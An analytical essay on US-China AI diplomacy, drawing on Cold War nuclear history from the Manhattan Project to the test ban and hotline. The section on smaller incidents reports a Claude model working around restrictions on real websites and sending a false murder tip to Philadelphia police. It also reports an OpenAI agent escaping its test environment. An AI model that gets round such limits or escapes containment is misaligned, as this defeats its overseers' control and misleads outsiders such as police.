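American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were mismatched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI came up again at the May 2026 Beijing summit, but *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody signed anything.

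In early September, Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) described plans for the first official talks of President Trump's second term devoted only to AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The talks had taken place by 24 September, when Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting the guardrails his officials were discussing. Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

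Within two days, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November. Their accounts match except that the White House used the term "super intelligence" and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) did not. China's Foreign Ministry added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

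Some people have likened the channel to the Cold War's red telephone, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it. Seven weeks later, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). In 1963, by contrast, negotiators had settled the cable route before they signed the hotline agreement.

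In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and American officials described two further understandings in interviews. Trump told NBC that the leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

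The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting is less detailed. It records Xi calling for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump calling for cooperation, but it describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

| Item | Who has announced it | What is missing |
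|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments | A published agenda |
| Incident channel | Both governments | A definition of an incident, staff, a procedure |
| Military crisis memorandum | China's Foreign Ministry | A signed text |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in an interview | Any definition |
| People in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | Rules, and a matching Chinese statement |

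The first two items are ordinary agreements, but the last two are so far one side's description of a conversation. As late as 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a much smaller category. Even the broader version might change little, because it would not require anyone to think for long before approving a strike. On the first day of the Iran war, American forces struck a target about every 90 seconds on average, and Amodei says that a human makes the final decision.

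The American government also opposes global rules. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation that sought to control AI. In September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But Xi has called for shared international rules and technical standards. This disagreement need not block a bilateral deal, since the hotline and the missile limits were also bilateral.

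The two governments' goals are a bigger obstacle. Three days before the summit, Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists export controls among the disputes the leaders left open. Bessent, in the same interview where he announced the military understanding, called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In Nye's terms, the dialogue so far uses new means to pursue old goals. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

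### Can smaller incidents teach as much?

The best hope of learning without a catastrophe is to learn from small failures. Some came to light in October 2026. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had acted in unintended ways on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies, while the company was testing it or using it internally. Claude had usually worked around a restriction. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a small Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia, and the police filed it as spam. Anthropic described the overall harm as minimal and cut off its internal tests from the live internet.

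The other concerned PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models to audit its code found two critical flaws, and the developers rushed out repairs on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked before website owners could install the repairs. Many people expected attackers to use AI to exploit them first, and organisations such as the BBC temporarily restricted access to their own sites, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts. Five days later, the only known successful attacks were on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left open.

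People did learn from both incidents, but mostly about means rather than priorities. Anthropic changed how it runs tests, and website owners found out how quickly they can install a patch. Anthropic's delay of its next training run was closer to a change of priorities, but it was not a response to any incident. People can also draw opposite conclusions from the PHP episode, either that AI found the holes before criminals did or that the web got through a bad week by luck.

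Both governments learned from the Cuban missile crisis at once, because Kennedy and Khrushchev faced the same danger on the same days. The October incidents happened to American companies and volunteer software maintainers, and Chinese leaders could read about them as they would a plane crash abroad. Some Chinese scholars are paying attention to such incidents. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the American and Chinese governments should keep talking, and cites a different case, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to the AI company Hugging Face.

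Late detection is a problem for the incident channel too. In the Philadelphia case, police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip. Bessent wants each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, but a government can't pass on what its companies haven't noticed. Warnings can also be dangerous to share. Telling Beijing about the PHP flaws before the repair was ready would have helped Chinese websites but also given Chinese hackers a means of attack. Washington ran no such risk if it told Moscow that a U-2 had lost its way.

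Small incidents did produce one good Cold War agreement. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships two days in a row in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed near an American aircraft carrier, killing the bomber's crew. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and in 1972 they agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and stop pointing guns and missiles at one another in mock attacks. The two navies met every year to review complaints.

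That was possible because both navies were involved in every incident, their officers could see what had happened, each side had caused incidents as well as suffered them, and neither gained much from bumping ships. AI incidents rarely meet these conditions, although governments could create some of them. Companies in both countries could report failures in a common form, and officials could discuss them every year, as the admirals did. This would make accidents less likely and give officials practice in believing each other. Like the naval agreement, though, it would not persuade either side to build less.

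### The head start

Optimists about AI diplomacy reply that nobody has to repeat the first 17 years of the nuclear age, because most of that time was spent inventing things that negotiators now have. In 1945 no theory of deterrence existed. The one ambitious early scheme, the Baruch Plan, had failed by the end of 1946. Scientists from the two blocs began their regular Pugwash meetings in 1957, and the modern idea of arms control, in which enemies cooperate to make war less likely without becoming friends, took shape only around 1960. The United States set up an arms control agency in 1961.

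Today's negotiators can copy the hotline rather than invent one. The incident channel came less than four years after ChatGPT first made most people notice AI, and without a crisis on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis. Unofficial contacts also started early. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have been holding talks on AI in national security for seven years, according to Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). Edelman said there that the talks rest on mutual interest, without mutual trust. Kennedy and Khrushchev's dealings in 1963 had the same basis.

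The head start consists mostly of ideas, and governments also need people to carry them out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up, the leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process". It adds that the United States replaces much of its senior bureaucracy every four years. Four years is more than 13 doublings at METR's current rate, so the systems one team discussed could be long out of date when the next team arrives.

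Concepts borrowed from the Cold War can also hide how much American and Chinese officials have yet to work out. American and Soviet officials argued for years before they shared even a rough idea of nuclear stability, and American and Chinese officials have no agreed equivalent for AI. They could still arrange within months to warn each other about accidents, which is worth doing, but without a shared idea of stability they have no common standard for judging whether a larger training run or a rival's lead makes them less safe.

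## Which Cold War lessons still apply?

American and Chinese officials have little time to learn from experience as their Cold War predecessors did, but they can borrow the Cold War lessons that rest on conditions AI also meets. Some of the most quoted lessons don't meet that standard. One that politicians rarely quote still applies, which is that a country can race hard against a rival that isn't racing.

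### The race with Germany

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that a uranium atom could split, and by the end of April 1939 Germany had a secret nuclear project. Physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In 1940 two of them, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, warned the British government that no shelter could protect people from such a bomb, and that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar one. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks the fear was justified even with hindsight, because Germany had an early start and enough industry.

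The Germans concluded before 1942 was over that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never built an industry around it. The American project had received top priority for supplies only that September.

The Americans took about two years to find out that Germany would not get a bomb. Ord is puzzled that the Allies went to great trouble to sabotage Germany's heavy water, a material for reactors, yet spied so little on the project itself. According to FAS (1994), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not succeed. They seem to have made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear.

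General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent the Alsos Mission to Europe to learn how far Germany's atomic program had got. In November 1944 it captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind even in reactor research. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later pointed out that the capture came eight months before the first American test, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

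Work did not slow down at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Everyone there knew that Japan lacked the means to build one, but few people asked whether they should go on, according to the CERN Courier. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British team, did. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. They soon conceded that the file was worthless, but they forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls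 him the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

Rotblat later asked others why they had stayed. Most often they said they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work. The money already spent was another reason to continue. In 1945 James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told the physicist Leo Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

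The Americans were therefore slow to learn that Germany had stopped its bomb programme, and by then their own project had other reasons to continue. Some of those reasons were respectable, since an invasion of Japan might have killed far more people than the bombs did. But the bombing also set off a race with the Soviet Union, which expanded its programme as soon as Hiroshima proved that a bomb was feasible. Einstein, who had signed the 1939 letter that alerted President Roosevelt, said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail. A decade later, the Americans built missiles to close a supposed gap with the Soviet Union, but they turned out to be ahead.

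Both conditions are present in AI. American analysts know little about the Chinese government's intentions, and American companies would keep building more capable models for their customers and investors even if China stopped.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Chinese companies compete at the frontier, and the Chinese government wants to lead in AI. A plan it published in 2017 called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But people disagree about whether the government is trying to build superintelligence first to dominate other countries.

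Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in what it says and does in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's stronger judgement that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

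Some evidence points the other way. DeepSeek has said from the start that it aims to build AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the eventual goal. These are company ambitions, much like OpenAI's, and the government's main AI plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. But the Chinese state can overrule its companies quickly, so it could adopt their goal.

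Some Chinese scholars worry that comparing AI to nuclear weapons could start an arms race. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting Past the Nuclear Analogy Trap"), an article in a Peking University journal, argue that telling the United States and China they must win a technological contest will make them more hostile and may push them into an AI arms race. They distinguish people who sincerely believe the comparison from those who use it to support a policy they already want, and they put American hawks in the second group. They also think the comparison could lead other countries to speed up AI development. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a bomb by a certain date, so a government that expects a similar treaty for AI has reason to advance as far as it can before the cutoff.

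The article shows how two scholars in Shanghai see the contest, but it is weak evidence of the state's secret intentions. Academics at Chinese state universities rarely contradict official policy on such a subject, and the official line is that China wants cooperation. The article's argument doesn't depend on those intentions, though. Rendall and his co-authors, writing from outside China, also conclude that Beijing may feel compelled to race if the idea that there is a race becomes widely accepted.

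China's position today resembles wartime Germany's in only some respects. Germany had a nuclear research programme but no effort to build a bomb, much as China has a strong AI industry but no visible state project for superintelligence. However, Germany had no working reactor in 1944, whereas leading Chinese models are perhaps 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If Beijing decided to race, it could do so within months. Any finding that China is not racing therefore needs to be rechecked often. A government that relied on an old one could fail to notice that China had started racing, the opposite of the American mistake in 1944 of fearing a German bomb project that did not exist.

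Analysts could look for a Chinese superintelligence project in the same way that the Soviet Union detected the American bomb project. Ord reports that in 1940 the Soviets inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb because prominent physicists and chemists had stopped appearing in the journals. A Chinese project would probably need to gather the best researchers, stop them publishing and take chips from companies that are short of them. So far, Chinese developers still publish papers and model weights. A government that says it is racing because of China could state in advance which of these signs would lead it to slow down if they remained absent. The Manhattan Project had no such rule, so its leaders never had to explain why they did not slow down after documents found in Strasbourg in 1944 showed that Germany was not close to a bomb.

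### How long secrets last

Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 typewritten pages on the atomic bomb. Ord lists what the spies sent and when.

| Date | What the Soviets learned |
|---|---|
| September 1941 | A summary of Britain's conclusion that a bomb was feasible |
| March 1943 | Reactors would make plutonium, which could fuel a bomb |
| March 1945 | Implosion, the method needed for a plutonium bomb, might work |
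| October 1945 | A detailed design of the implosion bomb, from Klaus Fuchs |

John Cairncross, a private secretary to a minister, supplied the British summary, which reached Moscow around the time American scientists saw the full report. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after the breakthrough, and cites a common estimate that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years.

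Trying to keep information secret could also reveal it. In August 1945 Groves released the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project, to set out what scientists could and could not discuss. One sentence mentioned that by-products of fission can stop a reactor's chain reaction, a problem Groves had meant to keep secret, and the second edition omitted it. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned which problem to worry about.

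Secrecy did work against a rival that was not paying attention to published research. Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite was suitable for reactors, and German scientists, who had measured graphite badly, kept relying on heavy water, whose supply the Allies could sabotage. But Ord doubts that publication would have helped the Germans much, because Soviet scientists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent journal and the Germans appear not to have noticed.

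Stolen secrets help a country less if it lacks the means to use them. Britain didn't need to steal secrets, because its scientists worked at Los Alamos, but it still didn't test a bomb until 1952. The Soviet Union lacked uranium more than ideas. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. The Soviets got round this partly by seizing uranium in Germany, which, according to the head of their programme, brought their first reactor forward by about a year. Ord argues that low-grade ore is so common that nobody could have controlled uranium permanently.

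Most of the reasons wartime secrecy failed also apply to AI. Important ideas fit in a person's head, rivals want them badly, and AI companies guard them less strictly than the Army guarded Los Alamos. A spy could also do more damage, since a stolen model, unlike a bomb design, is a finished product. Chips are a bottleneck, as uranium was, and may hold a rival back for longer, because many countries have uranium deposits but only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

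Ord expects spying to remain very effective. One objection is that the Soviet Union was unusually lucky in its spies. Many of them were communists who thought they were helping a wartime ally, and most refused payment. Few engineers in California feel that way about China. Ord accepts some of this, but he suspects that other beliefs, such as a commitment to open technology, could motivate spies in a similar way.

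The length of a lead may matter more in AI than it did for the bomb. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, if a secret leaks after two months, the follower is behind by a factor of about 1.5. If it leaks after two years, the factor is about 100. Secrets are unlikely to last for decades, but two years might be long enough for the leader.

Secrecy also does harm inside the country that imposes it. According to Hatz's review, the AI governance scholars Zaidi and Dafoe argue that it can badly damage an organisation's own deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. Rotblat's departure is a small example. He was one of the few people at Los Alamos who had drawn the obvious conclusion from Germany's failure, and security rules kept him from discussing it with the others.

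### The Baruch Plan

Early in 1946 the American government asked a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal how the world might control atomic energy. Because the group did not trust inspectors alone to catch cheating, its report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any country found mining uranium on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed to be doing with the ore.

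President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of this to the United Nations in June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages and give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then discuss controls. In July the United States exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the plan went no further.

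Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its programme while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans would also have kept the knowledge of how to make them, whatever happened. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to disarm first and trust that controls would follow. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk, which can happen even when both are sincere.

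Historians are less sure that a fairer plan would have worked. Besides Soviet fear of American dominance, Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the years from 1944 to 1951, blame growing hostility, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. In their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), they write that support for such radical schemes can be broad but "tenuous and cynical". They think politically savvy technical experts can play a critical role, and that the public can push governments towards cooperation but is easy to manipulate.

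In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr had proposed telling the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it and bringing them in as partners. Roosevelt was receptive, but Churchill rejected the idea outright. Ord notes that the West had little to lose, because Soviet spies already knew about the bomb, though he doubts that anyone can say whether Bohr's proposal would have prevented the arms race. Stalin might have refused any plan that left him without a bomb. That possibility doesn't make the Baruch Plan more workable, because a rival determined to catch up will also refuse a plan that keeps it behind.

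China would see a freeze on chip stocks at today's levels, or a rule that only countries with strong safety records may train the largest models, much as the Soviet Union saw the stages of the Baruch Plan. A cap on the largest training runs would limit the United States first, because it leads. China might find that easier to accept, but the United States would be asked to give something up.

### Bargaining from behind

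*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper by the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), makes the fullest recent case for using the Cold War as a guide. Ferguson compares the present to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. His evidence is Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first gave access only to selected organisations. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, which is within Ord's range for atomic secrets. Ferguson notes that OpenAI may have matched it almost at once, but that China had nothing comparable.

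Ferguson thinks China has good reason to fear that the United States will use such a lead while it lasts. He quotes Anthropic's goal for American policy, published in May 2026, "to lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities". In his worst case, China acts first. It might do so without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's trade and so gaining a hold over the chipmaker TSMC. To avoid this, he wants a new détente, like the easing of tension in the 1970s, built on AI arms control. The United States and China would use their joint dominance of advanced AI to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading, and the companies would make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

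He recognises that the history seems to count against him, because the Soviets would not discuss limits on their forces until they had caught up. He answers that China needs to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But a weaker country has as much reason to refuse limits on itself as to want them on its rival. The Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable between 1945 and 1949, and it responded by building a bomb.

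Ferguson's conclusion holds up better than his explanation. The Soviet Union accepted some limits while it was behind. In 1963, with far fewer long-range warheads than the United States, it signed the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, which did not stop it from building more missiles. Five years later it accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty made it one of the countries allowed to keep nuclear weapons. Ferguson's proposal is closer to that treaty than to the Baruch Plan, since China would help run the arrangement. The United States and China have also opened an AI dialogue since he wrote, which suggests that China will talk while it is behind, though it has not agreed to any limits. The United States would find it hard to offer China a share in running the arrangement while trying to lock in a two-year lead.

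The United States and China might be able to strike a bargain because neither leads in everything. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more missile launchers and the United States had better missiles with more warheads, so each had an advantage of its own to protect and one of the other's to limit. Ferguson lists China's advantages as electricity, the speed at which it builds data centres, and near-monopolies on critical materials such as gallium and germanium. He does not propose exchanging these for chips, but such an exchange would require each side to give up part of a lead.

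### Four other lessons

Mutual vulnerability, which many people would name as the main lesson of the Cold War, still protects the United States and China from invasion, but not from a rival's AI lead. Rendall and his co-authors fear that a few well-behaved AI systems could make governments and companies complacent about control, just as the absence of nuclear war has led governments since the Cold War to behave as if deterrence will work forever.

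Rivals can share safety methods, as the United States did with its locks for nuclear weapons. Hatz summarises a finding by Jeffrey Ding that how much they can share depends on how complicated the technology is. A simple device is easy to describe, but help with a complex system requires experts to work together closely and reveal sensitive details. Methods for controlling AI are probably complex too, so sharing general findings will be much easier than sharing working tools.

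Another lesson is to limit things both sides can count, as with missile launchers in 1972. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, suggests that governments could track chips as they track weapons-grade uranium. They could, but the count would become less informative each year. Su and Jia identify a deeper difference. Nuclear inspectors have to locate a known danger, but neither AI regulators nor AI companies can say in advance what the danger will be.

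Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear work was never purely technical. Governments negotiated it, and most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons arose from disagreements about where it lay. She writes that governments adopted the instruments they would accept, not the most foolproof ones. A flawed count of AI chips that two countries accept may therefore be worth more than a better measure that one of them rejects.

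Crisis communication is the lesson that depends on the fewest conditions. Like the hotline, an AI incident channel relies on both sides fearing accidents, and neither has to give up anything it values. Eoin McNamara would go further and revive the Cold War idea that one side makes a small concession and invites the other to match it. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the test ban followed within two months. McNamara thinks the European Union might be the most willing to start. It would risk little, but because it trails both leaders, its restraint would put little pressure on either.

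The case for technical groundwork rests on how long some treaties took to work. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify the treaty for sixteen years, largely because officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. This showed that Moscow would tolerate foreign instruments. Two years later each government measured an explosion at the other's site. They then agreed on detailed checks, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

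This lesson applies more strongly to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the years after the war as a rare period in which great powers seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive, and Hatz concludes from such studies that these openings are brief. A government that has no tested way to monitor a data centre when the next opening comes will have to improvise one or miss the chance. Monitoring methods would also need constant updating. A seismometer designed in 1986 still measured the right thing in 1990, but a device for monitoring AI may not stay useful that long.

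### The lessons compared

| Lesson | What made it true | Does that hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A country can race against a rival that is not running | Poor information about the rival, and a project with reasons of its own to continue | Yes, but China could start quickly |
| Secrecy does not hold a lead for long | Determined spies, and knowledge that fits on paper or in someone's head | Yes for methods and models, less so for chips; even a short lead may matter |
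| Rivals refuse plans that freeze the leader's advantage | A rival that could catch up and that nobody could force to sign | Yes |
| Mutual vulnerability brings stability | Weapons sure to survive an attack | Against invasion, yes; against an AI lead, no |
| Limit what both sides can count | Launchers that were large and slow to build | Partly, because each chip keeps doing more |
| Set up crisis communication early | A shared fear of accidents, and a low price | Yes, if companies report incidents promptly |
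| Do the technical work before politics allows a deal | Short political openings, and instruments that took years to prove | Yes, but the tools will age faster |

The Cold War lessons that apply best to AI are about how governments behave when they are afraid, proud or badly informed, because people have changed little since 1946. Lessons that depend on the physical properties of weapons apply less well.

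### Lessons without blueprints

Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, thinks history offers lessons but no blueprints, and she warns against taking too much from simple comparisons. She thinks it too simple to say that Hiroshima convinced world leaders that they had to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Several of the people who shaped early nuclear policy doubted that this was possible. The first international nuclear agency took more than a decade to create, and Eisenhower's proposal for it was also a bid for American leadership and a way to turn public attention from bombs to power stations. She would expect governments that propose rules for AI to have similarly mixed motives.

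Su and Jia go further and regard the nuclear comparison as a trap. They argue that nuclear technology and AI are each exceptions among the technologies of their time, and that people mistake this for a resemblance between the two. They suggest other analogies that would alarm the public less, including electricity, food safety and the sweetener aspartame, which, like AI, is an ingredient of many other products. Their criticism is fair to anyone who wants to copy the nuclear treaties whole. It applies less to a lesson that someone has checked condition by condition, and their own warning about countries rushing to beat a treaty is a lesson from nuclear history.

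Eoin McNamara offers a modest defence of the comparison. He observes that officials facing something unfamiliar will look for precedents anyway, so they may as well look at more than the arms race. Ord likens the bomb's history to "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", useful for its warnings but not as a map.

Su and Jia distinguish between believing a comparison and using one, which suggests a way to test anybody who invokes the Manhattan Project. Someone who is really learning from it will also accept the inconvenient parts. If they cite the urgency of 1942, they should be able to say what they would have done in November 1944, when papers found in Strasbourg showed that Germany had stopped.
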